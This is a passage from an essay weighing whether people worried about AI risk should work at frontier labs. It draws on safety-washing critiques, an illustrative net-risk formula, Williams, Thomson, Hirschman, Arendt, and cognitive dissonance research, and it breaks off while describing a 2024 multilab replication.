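Remmelt argues that safety staff can help a lab's business even when their research achieves nothing. A lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. Critics call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Respected researchers known to fear AI are especially useful for it, because outsiders assume they would not work somewhere reckless.

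The objection also applies to anyone who recommends the jobs. One commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours gave the labs a "halo effect" by sending idealistic people to them. In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours defended its listings and said a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Remmelt complained that its job board included product engineering and IT support jobs. By 2026, the only jobs it listed at the three leading labs were in safety, policy and security, which is closer to what Remmelt wanted but still far from a boycott.

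Another commenter replied with the standard replaceability argument that if a worried person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the safety-washing will continue "just marginally less effectively". Remmelt would count that as progress, and would rather see less talented, sketchier-looking people join the labs so that the public trusts the labs less.

People who take these jobs often say that their concern for safety makes them hard to replace, which creates a difficulty for the inside rationale. If they are right, the reassurance they give is also hard to replace, since an unknown engineer who never worried about AI could not provide it.

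Carlsmith accepts that his choice might signal more approval of Anthropic than he feels. He wrote a long post explaining his decision partly to correct that impression, and said he would not feel obliged to defend the company's conduct. He also acknowledged that some of the signal is accurate, because he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors. His candor helps people who read the post closely, but few legislators or customers will. Most will know only that a prominent person who worries about AI now works at Anthropic.

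But the credibility that makes insiders reassuring also makes their warnings persuasive, so the legitimacy objection is stronger against employees who keep their fears private than against those who regularly warn the public that their employer's technology could cause mass deaths.

### Weakening the pressure from outside

Elmore thinks the worst effect of lab jobs is that they keep people quiet. Some employees have signed nondisclosure agreements. Some people outside the labs stay quiet because they hope to work there, need to cooperate with people who do, or trust friends who tell them the companies are good. Elmore was writing mainly for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money and has supplied many safety researchers. She expects that if all the effective altruists at the labs quit, almost nothing would change there, but the movement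 would be freer to demand regulation.

A reader asked whether the labs might get worse if less scrupulous people replaced the safety-minded staff. Elmore thought the replacements would make little difference, because the safety-minded staff weren't influencing the companies anyway. Her argument differs from the claim that safety researchers speed up the race. On her view, if their leaving would barely affect the labs, most of the good must come from what they do next, and a researcher who quits and then says nothing would achieve little.

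Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, makes a more moderate version of the argument. The "inside game" means building trust with people at the labs and looking for compromises, and the "outside game" means applying public pressure. Douglas thinks AI safety needs both but that money and status draw people toward the inside game. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Junior researchers hesitate to criticize the labs, and some reportedly apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a lab job. Several of these observations are impressions or secondhand reports, but it is plausible that a lab can quiet its critics without threats if enough of them want to work there.

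Carlsmith agrees that the concentration of talent at Anthropic is a problem. It may encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticize the company, and leave the safety community too exposed to one organization's mistakes. He sees some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues and thinks Anthropic is the best place for his work, but says he is otherwise mostly "biting the bullet" on the problem.

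A commenter who disagreed with Elmore thought people seeking jobs in AI policy felt more pressure to keep quiet than those dealing with the labs. The commenter thought some people should keep their distance from the companies, but not everyone needs to. The commenter added that a lab job can give someone a better platform, and that a safety paper from Google DeepMind had probably received more attention than it would have from an unknown group.

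This stems from a disagreement about what is politically possible. Elmore argued that countries have made nonproliferation treaties before, whereas technical alignment can't be done in time. The commenter answered that a pause would be harder to achieve than any of those treaties because AI is so valuable commercially. Someone who agrees with Elmore will see every talented campaigner who joins a lab as a serious loss. The employees' statement of July 2026 complicates her view, since more than a thousand people inside the labs used their positions to ask for the means to slow down.

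The alternatives to a lab job have also improved. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Researchers can now work on the newest systems without joining a lab, although outside evaluators still depend on what the labs are willing to show them.

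### The formula with the refusers' inputs

Most of these objections change an input in the formula for net risk removed, (1 − r) × a × b − h. The formula gave 6 in a million for the hypothetical researcher with a test for deceptive models. The refusers' inputs below are illustrative, as the original ones were.

Refusers may think the researcher is easier to replace. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a model built by a student choosing a career, counts only 30 percent of a new researcher's contribution as additional, which corresponds to r = 0.7. The student calls this figure a judgment call. Refusers would also lower the chance that the lab adopts the work (here to 5 percent) and the benefit if it does (here to 20 in a million), because they think the research misses the hard problems or that the lab will respond by taking more risk. They would raise the harm to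 20 in a million to include help for capabilities research, a better reputation for the lab and quieter critics.

| Input | Original value | Refusers' value | Net risk removed if only this input changes (per million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaceability (r) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Chance of adoption (a) | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| Benefit if adopted (b) | 100 | 20 | −2 |
| Harm (h) | 4 | 20 | −10 |
| All four inputs | | | −19.7 |

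The disagreement about harm changes the result most. This is partly because of the choice of 20, but the more general reason is that the first three inputs only determine the size of the benefit, which began at 10 in a million. Changing them can't bring the result below −4, even if the research is useless. The harm has no such limit, and with these numbers it matters more than any other single input once it exceeds 12 in a million.

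The harm estimate also matters most if we start from the refusers' figures. Their result would rise from −19.7 to −3.7 if they accepted only the original figure for harm, and to −18.5 if they accepted only the original figure for benefit, so neither change alone would make the job worth taking.

A much larger benefit would change this. The defender who imagined one person improving the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point was assuming a benefit of 100 in a million after all the discounts, ten times the original figure. Someone who believed that could accept the refusers' estimate of harm and still take the job. The size of the harm is therefore decisive mainly for researchers who expect to do a modest amount of good.

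Estimates of the value of safety careers can easily leave out the possibility that safety research makes things worse, which one commenter called the biggest omission in the student's model. In the discussion, the student suggested a 10 percent chance that the research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth, and the chance of backfiring would have to reach 50 percent to eliminate it. Refusers therefore have to show that backfiring is likely, not just possible, or that the damage would be much greater than the benefit.

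### George and the keener chemist

Some people would refuse a lab job even if the formula gave a positive answer. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. He can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. By taking the job, George would support his family and slow the weapons research.

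On these facts, a utilitarian would easily conclude that George should take the job. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. He objects to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. A utilitarian would have him set that commitment aside because another man is keen to do the work, which treats George as little more than a channel for good and bad results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between people's actions and their deepest convictions.

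The example shows that replaceability doesn't settle what a person should do. "Someone else would have done it" may be true, and refusing may even make things worse, but George would still be the one making the weapons. The example doesn't show that refusing does any good, because Williams set it up so that George's refusal does harm. Readers can accept everything Williams says about how taking the job would feel and still think George should take it.

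George's case is closest to that of an engineer who makes models more powerful and says, "Better me than someone who doesn't care." Opponents of lab jobs point out that this argument works best if the engineer is no better at the job than the person who would otherwise have it, and they do not want humanity's future to depend on that. George has the same problem, because he helps by being less productive than his rival, and an employer who noticed might replace him with the rival.

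The example fits a safety researcher badly, because George doesn't expect to influence what the laboratory does. He would do the work he opposes, only more slowly. A safety researcher hopes to do different work, and to change what the lab builds or how it builds it. Suppose the colleague had instead asked George to stop germs from escaping. George might still refuse to work for the laboratory, but his opposition to biological weapons would now also give him a reason to accept. Someone whose deepest commitment is to prevent an AI catastrophe could betray that commitment more by staying away from the lab than by joining it.

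The two cases also differ in smaller ways. George's colleague knows exactly who will take the job and how that person will behave, whereas a lab applicant has to guess. George is also desperate for work, while people who can get a research job at a frontier lab usually have other options. Need is therefore a weaker excuse for taking a lab job, and they would give up less by refusing than George would.

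### Harmful, or wrong in itself

Opponents often mix claims about consequences with claims that the work is wrong whatever its effects. One way to separate them is to ask whether an opponent would drop the objection if the job were shown to reduce the risk. Objections about capabilities research, weak influence and the loss of outside campaigners should then disappear, though an objection about complicity might remain.

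Elmore makes both kinds of objection. Her claim that insiders have no influence is about consequences, and evidence could refute it. In her farewell to the effective altruism forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work*, she also tells its members to be ashamed of their complicity and accuses people at the labs of "betraying humanity". One reader, who reported giving $30,000 to Pause AI, replied that Elmore was wrong to condemn the whole movement. Another thought she might basically be right, and blamed the lack of open opposition to lab jobs mainly on conformity and fear of social consequences.

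One possible basis for the moral objection is that the labs impose a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith accepts much of this, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But it doesn't follow that all employees share equally in the wrong. An engineer who trains the next model helps impose the risk, while a colleague who looks for the model's flaws may be trying to reduce it. To condemn both, an opponent has to argue that joining a lab is itself wrong, perhaps because every employee helps keep it going.

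Remmelt argues that one person's refusal to work at a lab may achieve nothing, just as one protester achieves little, but that a community refusing together could show the public that it does not condone the race. On this view, applicants should ask what rule people worried about AI should follow as a group. Carlsmith takes this kind of reasoning seriously but doubts that it rules out every lab job.

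A collective refusal would still have to work, and Karnofsky expected it to slow AI development only slightly. Worried people also tend to prefer the companies they consider careful, so Anthropic would probably lose a larger share of its staff to a boycott than a rival that had never attracted them. Opponents who think Anthropic is as dangerous as the others can accept that result, but those who think it is somewhat safer have to hope that the public pressure would slow its rivals too.

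## What sociology says the reasoning does for a person and a firm

Whether or not the inside rationale is correct, it affects the people who hear it and how those who believe it behave at work.

### Why people explain some jobs and not others

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he published a long essay explaining why, which few people do when they join a bank. C. Wright Mills's *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) offers a theory of when people give such explanations and what they are for.

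Mills, an American sociologist, treated motives as things that people claim for themselves and attribute to others, mostly when somebody has questioned what they did. This differs from the usual view of a motive as a force inside someone, which the person then reports more or less honestly. The stated motive has to be one that the questioner might accept, and each social setting has its own stock of acceptable motives, or "vocabulary of motive". Mills gave the example of a medieval monk who wrote that he had fed a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Modern readers, who are used to explaining behavior by sex rather than by the glory of God, suspect that he was attracted to her.

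On this view, critics who say that lab employees are "really" in it for the money may only have chosen a motive from a different vocabulary, without looking any deeper than the employees have. They need evidence for that motive as much as the employees need it for their own account.

Mills also thought that the motives people expect to give can change what they do. Someone considering an unusual step may first wonder how they would explain it afterwards. A worried researcher with a job offer can imagine explaining the decision to friends in AI safety. If those friends already accept "I can do more good from inside", the offer is easier to take, even if the researcher is completely sincere.

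### Excuses and justifications

Sociologists call such explanations "accounts", a term that comes from Scott and Lyman's *Accounts* (1968), which divides them into excuses and justifications. People who give an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, like a driver who ran a red light because the brakes failed. People who give a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was wrong, like a driver who ran the light because a passenger was bleeding to death.

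Scott and Lyman listed several kinds of excuse, including accidents and biological drives. The most relevant to a race is scapegoating, in which people say they were responding to someone else's conduct.

An account works only if the audience accepts it. When Carlsmith explained his move, Elmore replied, "Sellout". The same explanation can satisfy a former colleague who has considered a similar job but fail completely with someone who campaigns to close the labs.

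### Breaking a rule you believe in

Some accounts let people break a rule they still believe in. Sykes and Matza (1957) developed this idea in *Techniques of Neutralization* to explain juvenile delinquency. They concluded that many delinquents believed in the rules they broke, contrary to a leading theory at the time that delinquents had learned a morality in which crime was good. Many delinquents seemed ashamed when caught, and they often admired honest people. They also drew lines between those they could rob and those they couldn't, such as friends. Sykes and Matza acknowledged that much of the evidence for guilt was clinical or impressionistic.

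Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents stretch the exceptions that ordinary morality already contains. Criminal law, for example, accepts defenses such as necessity and self-defense. A boy who shoplifts can believe that stealing is wrong and still find some reason why this theft doesn't count. In their view, such reasons often come before the act and make it possible, whereas most people regarded them as rationalizations made afterward.

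They described five techniques, each with a slogan. The lab versions below are hypothetical.

| Technique | Delinquent's slogan | What a lab employee might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | "Someone will build it anyway." |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | "My part of the work isn't dangerous." |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | No close equivalent |
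| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | "The critics just want to feel pure." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | "I'm doing this for humanity." |

Sykes and Matza noted that people can deny the victim by saying the victim deserved the harm or, in a milder form, when the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction. The milder form comes closer to describing people at AI labs. None of them says that the victims of an AI catastrophe would deserve it, but it is hard to picture the deaths of billions of people in an event that may never happen.

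### The four claims as accounts

The claim that someone will build the technology anyway relies on what Sykes and Matza called denial of responsibility. They wrote that a delinquent who uses this technique sees himself as a kind of billiard ball, pushed into new situations by outside forces. Employees who see the race as unstoppable can think of themselves similarly.

The resemblance is only partial, because few lab employees would say they had no choice about where to work. They usually mean that their choice makes little difference to whether AI arrives, which is closer to denying the injury. The distinction affects which evidence matters. Many of them could have taken several other jobs, which would count against a claim that they had no choice. To test the claim that their choice makes little difference, we have to ask who would have replaced them and how many refusals it would take to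 slow the race.

When employees add that rivals force their company to hurry, they are also scapegoating in Scott and Lyman's sense. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his concern was mainly about what this fear might lead people to accept later. Some fear of rivals is reasonable, but an employee who overestimates how close or reckless a rival is will find the job easier to defend, and so has little reason to check the estimate.

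"My presence changes how my employer builds it" is a factual claim. It becomes an account, specifically a justification, when the speaker adds that the change does more good than harm. The speaker then accepts responsibility for working at the lab but cites the results to deny that doing so is wrong.

This justification resembles an appeal to higher loyalties, except that Sykes and Matza's delinquents put a small group, such as a gang or a friend, ahead of society, while lab employees say they are serving everyone alive. Serving everyone sounds more admirable, but it is harder to check than helping a friend, who can tell you whether you helped. An outsider might also suspect that loyalty to a smaller group, such as the employee's own team, matters more than the employee realizes.

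None of the five techniques exactly covers weighing good against harm, but the criminologist Carl Klockars described something like it in *The Professional Fence* (1974), a study of a dealer in stolen goods. The dealer thought his good deeds more than made up for his crimes, and Klockars called this reasoning the metaphor of the ledger. A safety researcher at a lab reasons similarly, but is trying to reduce the danger the lab creates, whereas the dealer's kindness to other people did nothing to undo the thefts. If the researcher is right that the good outweighs the harm, that is a good reason to take the job.

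A promise to leave if things get worse concerns future conduct, so it is neither an excuse nor a justification. In an account, it serves to show that the speaker still holds the norm against building dangerous AI. The promise can earn trust immediately, while any sacrifice comes later, if at all.

Overall, neutralization fits the inside rationale less well than it fits shoplifting. Delinquents in Sykes and Matza's theory play down the harm, but lab employees often acknowledge it. Carlsmith, for example, was far from denying the injury when he wrote openly about the chance that his new employer would cause human extinction.

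Such candor may itself be a neutralization for some employees, because people who confess are harder to condemn. But if both hiding the harm and admitting it count as evidence of neutralization, no statement by a lab employee could count against the theory.

The theory also requires that the person hold the norm. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has nothing to neutralize. Working at a lab is legal and prestigious, and the people most likely to demand an explanation for it are those who already take the danger seriously. So people who give the inside rationale are probably addressing mainly others in AI safety and their own conscience.

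Classifying a reason this way does not show that it is false. A driver who says that a passenger was bleeding to death, for example, may be telling the truth. Sykes and Matza said they were studying what these reasons did, not whether they were valid.

### What the company gets

Companies give their employees ways to explain and justify their conduct, which sociologists call accounts. In *Organizational accounts*, Smith and Asher connected Scott and Lyman's remark that organizations "systematically provide accounts" for their members with earlier research on the ideologies that large organizations develop to keep members dedicated and impress outsiders. For instance, a university administrator may defend extra money for the library by saying that books are vital to good teaching.

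Anthropic's "calculated bet" can work in the same way. Staff who accept it don't have to come up with their own defense of the company when a friend asks about their job. It also helps the company recruit people who would feel uneasy working for a lab that wanted only to make money. The company's leaders may have adopted the argument because they believe it, and it would still help with recruitment.

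But this account also exposes the company to criticism. Mills thought that people take a stated motive as a guide to what the speaker will do next. If a company says it is in the race to make AI safer, its employees have grounds to complain when it cuts corners, and journalists have a standard to judge it by. A company that had promised only profits, by contrast, could cut its safety budget without contradicting itself. This is an advantage of the inside rationale, provided that employees who believe it are willing to complain.

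### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asian policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States turned a limited involvement in Vietnam into a major war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had become of the several doubters inside the government, some of whom were very senior.

According to Thomson, an official's most important asset was "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made colleagues listen. Officials might lose it by objecting too often, so they were strongly tempted to give way on the present question in order to be effective on a later one. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap and saw it catch even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure. It also kept people from resigning in protest. Their reasoning was very close to the inside rationale, since they thought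 that by staying they might prevent a few bad things and perhaps achieve a few good ones.

Doubters who did speak up met with what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues periodically invited him to make his case, but the war kept escalating. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed hearing his own boss call him "my favorite dove".

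The doubters' sincerity also made them useful to the administration in public relations, since they seemed best able to calm other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and had misgivings about the war, spent three quarters of his working days answering critics and meeting delegations of protesters. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. Opponents of lab jobs similarly complain that safety staff lend a lab their good name.

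He also observed that specialists lost influence as an issue grew more important. The most sensitive decisions moved up to a few busy generalists, who sometimes considered the papers too secret to show to the experts. If labs work the same way, safety staff may have much say over routine tests but very little over the decision to train a much more dangerous model. Employees who had won many small arguments could then badly overestimate their chance of winning a big one.

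Thomson's essay is one participant's recollection of one government, and he couldn't show that louder dissent would have stopped the war. He conceded that things might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Defenders of taking lab jobs can therefore say that Ball slowed the escalation a little, while opponents can say that he made it easier for everyone else to accept.

Also unlike Thomson's officials, some lab employees warn the public while keeping their jobs, as Marks and Hubinger did. This counts against the trap having silenced lab employees in general. It is weaker evidence against domestication, because a company can tolerate an employee who says that AI may kill everyone and still train the next model on schedule. Objections to particular decisions would be better evidence against domestication, but outsiders seldom hear about them.

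### When it makes sense to wait

Saving one's influence isn't always a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee can make one serious objection, which has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and that each new model matters twice as much as the one before. Suppose also that the employee has a 40 percent chance of losing the standing to object between one release and the next, perhaps because a sympathetic manager leaves.

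If preventing a bad decision about the first model is worth 1 unit, objecting to it has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Waiting to object until the second model is worth 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and waiting until the third is worth 0.288. Each delay raises the expected value by a fifth, so waiting for the next model always seems sensible.

But the chance of still having any standing by the fifth release is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. If a hundred employees saved their objection for the fifth model, about 87 would lose their standing before then. If they kept waiting for a more important model, almost none would ever object, and Thomson's colleagues could have behaved this way without being cowards.

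In general, waiting is worthwhile if g × s is greater than 1, where g is how many times more important the next decision will be and s is the chance of still having influence when it comes. In the example, g × s is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the true value of s were 0.4, g × s would be 0.8, and each delay would reduce the expected value by a fifth. Employees who are too confident about keeping their influence will therefore stay silent when they should speak.

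The calculation assumes that objecting uses up influence, which isn't always true. Someone who raises a problem early and turns out to be right may be more persuasive next time. An employee can also avoid endlessly postponing an objection by deciding beforehand which release to object to and telling a colleague.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Customers who stop buying a product show the company that something is wrong, but they don't explain what. Complaining takes more effort but gives the company more information about the problem.

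Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. This supports the inside rationale, because if the most worried researchers leave a lab, those who remain may be less likely to object. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful partly because it keeps the people who care most in place long enough to try voice.

But he also thought that voice works better when leaving is a real option, because managers can more easily ignore someone who will stay no matter what. This is a serious problem for people who hold the inside rationale. They believe the lab would be more dangerous without them, and managers who know this have little reason to fear a threat to resign.

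To see why, suppose an employee thinks that staying does 10 units of good while the lab is careful and 6 units once it starts to rush. If the best job elsewhere would do only 2 units of good, the employee will stay in both cases, and the managers can rush without losing this person. If the outside job would do 8 units, the employee will stay only while the lab is careful, which gives the managers a reason to be careful if they want to keep the employee.

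Better jobs outside the labs can therefore give the people inside more power. Acting together can help too, since a lab that could replace one researcher may not be able to replace thirty. A threat to quit is weaker if quitting would cost the employee a lot of money. But when someone gives up money to leave, outsiders have more reason to believe them, as they did with Coxon.

Hirschman discussed the Vietnam officials himself, drawing on Thomson's essay. He pointed out that once a dissenter has an official role, colleagues know what he will say and can discount it in advance. By accepting the role, the dissenter also gives up his strongest weapon, which is to resign in protest.

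He noticed that such people also find it hard to leave because leaving does not free them from what the organization does. Customers who dislike a car can buy another, but officials who resign over a war still live in the country fighting it, and researchers who quit a lab still live in a world with its AI. Officials and researchers may therefore feel they have to stay to prevent the worst, and the worse the organization gets, the more there is to prevent. Someone who stays at a careful lab because it is careful, and would stay at a reckless one because it needs careful people, would not leave however reckless the lab became.

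Such a person may be right, since a reckless lab does have more dangers to reduce, but it is probably also less willing to listen. In the formula for net risk removed, (1 − r) × a × b − h, suppose that the benefit of a safety measure (b) doubles from 100 to 200 in a million because the lab has become more reckless, while the chance of adoption (a) falls from 20 to 5 percent. If the other numbers stay the same, the risk removed by the job falls from 6 in a million to 1 in a million.

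### Arendt on the lesser evil

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, raised a harsher objection to staying in office. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she discussed Germans who served the Nazi state and later said they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things from happening. They accused people who had withdrawn from public life of caring only about their own souls.

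Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also thought the Nazi regime had deliberately used their reasoning. It introduced its measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one, reasoning that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse could have happened. Because they compared each step with a more terrible alternative, they lost sight of how far they had already gone.

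She allowed that the lesser-evil argument might have made political sense for people who tried to overthrow Hitler early on. She thought that only insiders could bring down a totalitarian government, unless it lost a war. But the people who used the argument were generally civil servants whose expertise the regime needed to survive, not conspirators. Part of her complaint was that they claimed credit for an opportunity they had never used.

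Arendt also preferred the question "Why did you support?" to "Why did you obey?", because leaders can do nothing without other people's help, so adults who carry out orders are supporting the enterprise. She thought the regime would have been helpless if enough people had withheld their support. This is similar to the argument for collectively refusing lab jobs.

Arendt did accept that people who are powerless to affect what a government does may keep out of it without being irresponsible. Lab employees often draw the opposite conclusion from their own powerlessness. They reason that because they can't stop the race, it is better to join it and make it a little safer. Arendt's argument allows this only if they have some real influence over how the lab behaves.

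The comparison has limits, and it would be absurd to apply Arendt's moral verdict to employees of AI companies. She was writing about a state that deliberately murdered millions of people, and she said most of her argument applied to totalitarian governments, not to dictatorships in general. AI companies are trying to build a useful product, and their employees can resign without risking their lives.

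Her point about gradual steps transfers more easily, because it depends only on what people compare themselves with. Employees who ask whether their lab is more careful than its most reckless rival can keep answering yes while both labs become more dangerous. They would notice the change sooner if they compared the lab with what they would have accepted when they joined.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully give a more hopeful account of working from inside in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). Their "tempered radicals" are people committed both to their organization and to a cause that may conflict with its dominant culture. A typical example is a feminist executive in a company run mostly by men. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience.

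Meyerson and Scully described people who managed to keep both commitments, partly by pursuing small wins. A small win is a limited change achievable without first transforming the whole organization, and it may reveal allies or resistance. Tempered radicals also kept up friendships with outsiders who shared their cause, which helped them remember what they had originally wanted. Meyerson and Scully acknowledged that this was hard. Such people risk seeming like hypocrites to both sides, and the organization may gradually absorb them.

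This is a partial answer to Thomson. Ball was trying to change other people's decision, and they could listen politely and carry on. A tempered radical often starts with something within their own control, such as whom to interview for a job. The equivalent at a lab would be a researcher who builds a better safety test and persuades one team to use it. The effectiveness trap threatens that researcher less than someone who plans to object to a release, because building the test doesn't require years of silence beforehand.

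But small wins may do less for AI safety than for fairness at work. Hiring a few more women benefits those women even if the rest of the company stays the same, whereas if a lab adopts a slightly better test and then builds a far more dangerous model, the overall risk may still rise. Small wins are most likely to help if they keep their value as models improve or if other labs can copy them.

The study also wasn't designed to measure how often tempered radicals succeed. It documents what some people did to make changes and keep their convictions, which shows that the role is possible. To estimate a new employee's chances, we would also need to know about those who gave up the cause and those who left.

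### Interviews with technology ethics staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is an interview study of people with a similar job at technology companies. They were responsible for bringing ethics into product development, and tried to make AI products fairer or less harmful. Some still worked in the industry, and at least one had left the company whose AI ethics work he had started. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for practices that their companies had not yet made routine.

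They described three main obstacles. Their companies prioritized launching products, so it was hard to get attention for ethics. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that the ethics staff relied on. Someone who is reserving their influence for an important decision can lose it in a reorganization.

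The study concluded that companies left too much to individuals. Without a reliable process for handling ethical problems, someone had to volunteer to raise them and take the risk of doing so. A participant called Dave said he left after realizing there were "really no protections in place for me". Even the study's participants worried about being recorded, quoted or identified.

These findings suggest that employees may stay silent because they fear for their careers, which is a simpler explanation than the effectiveness trap. The inside rationale lets them describe their silence more flatteringly, because saving their influence for something bigger is easier to accept than being scared of their manager. Both motives may be true of the same person, who may not know which matters more.

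It is hard to say how far this applies to safety staff at frontier labs. Their skills are scarce, and some of them work for leaders who share their fears, so they may be able to object more safely than Dave could. But they may object to the company's main product rather than to one of its features, and changing the main product would cost the company more.

No comparable interview study of safety staff at frontier labs appears to exist. The closest recent work, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), combined a survey with interviews of experts in AI safety and ethics, but it covered the use of research on people in their field, not their reasons for working where they do. Researchers studying lab employees would have to ask them when they had kept quiet about a decision they thought dangerous, and what they had been waiting for. Answering would often be riskiest for the employees who had the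 most to report.

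## Cognitive dissonance and the pull of pay and colleagues

People who think their employer's technology may kill everyone can also find it uncomfortable to explain to themselves why they work there. The theory of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s, suggests that they might come to believe in their own influence because the belief makes the job easier to live with.

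### Festinger's theory

The American social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs or to act against what they believe, and that this discomfort pushes them to get rid of the conflict.

FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of Paul, whose meat-eating conflicts with his values. Paul could change his behavior and give up meat. He could change his belief and decide that animals don't suffer much. He could add a belief that reconciles the two, such as that the "ethical meat" he buys doesn't really harm animals. Or he could play down the conflict by telling himself that what one person eats hardly matters.

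A worried lab employee has the same options. They can resign, decide that AI is fairly safe after all, or treat extinction less seriously, for example by joking about it with colleagues. They can also add a belief, such as that the lab would be worse without them or that someone else would build the technology anyway. The inside rationale is one of these added beliefs, which can be true as well as comforting.

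Sykes and Matza thought that a neutralization usually comes before the act and makes it possible. Dissonance reduction mostly comes afterwards, because people's beliefs have little to clash with until they have acted or committed themselves. A researcher who first took up the idea of influence from inside in the month after signing a contract might have done so to feel better about the job, but one who argued for it years before any lab made an offer did not. The line between before and after isn't always clear, since people can spend weeks half-committed to an offer.

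### One dollar or twenty

The theory makes a surprising prediction about money, which Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested on 71 male students at Stanford. (Festinger's coauthor was James Merrill Carlsmith, a psychologist, who should not be confused with Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic.)

Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely said that the study was about how expectations affect performance, and that the person who usually told the next student how enjoyable the tasks were couldn't come. He offered some students $1 to fill in and others $20, worth more than $200 today. The next student was really an undergraduate working for the experimenters. A control group wasn't asked to fill in.

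Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

| Group | Mean rating |
|---|---:|
| Control, no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |

The students who had lied for $1 rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable, while those who had lied for $20 rated them much as the control group did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the better-paid students felt little discomfort. The others had no such excuse and eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

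They treated the amount of dissonance as depending on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the weight of the thoughts that clash with the act and C is that of the thoughts that support it. If D is 6 and C is 2, the ratio is 0.75. If a large payment raises C to 18, the ratio falls to 0.25, and the pressure to change one's mind falls with it.

The interviewer also asked students to rate the study's scientific importance. The $1 students rated it higher than the $20 students did, although chance could explain the difference. This is the part of the experiment most like the inside rationale, because students could excuse the lie by believing it served something important.

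Festinger and Carlsmith analyzed only 20 students in each group, after dropping seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Most of those dropped had become suspicious, refused the money or told the undergraduate the truth. Excluding such people can exaggerate an effect, because those who won't go along with a lie may also be the least likely to change their minds.

### Thirty-nine laboratories try again

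Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse. The reasoning was similar, because people who volunteer can't excuse what they did by saying they were following orders. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 people and using 3,822 in the main analysis. The 1983 experiment it adapted had ten people in each group.

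The students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters told one group to write them and reminded a second group that it could refuse. A third group, which could also refuse, wrote about other topics the university might look into.

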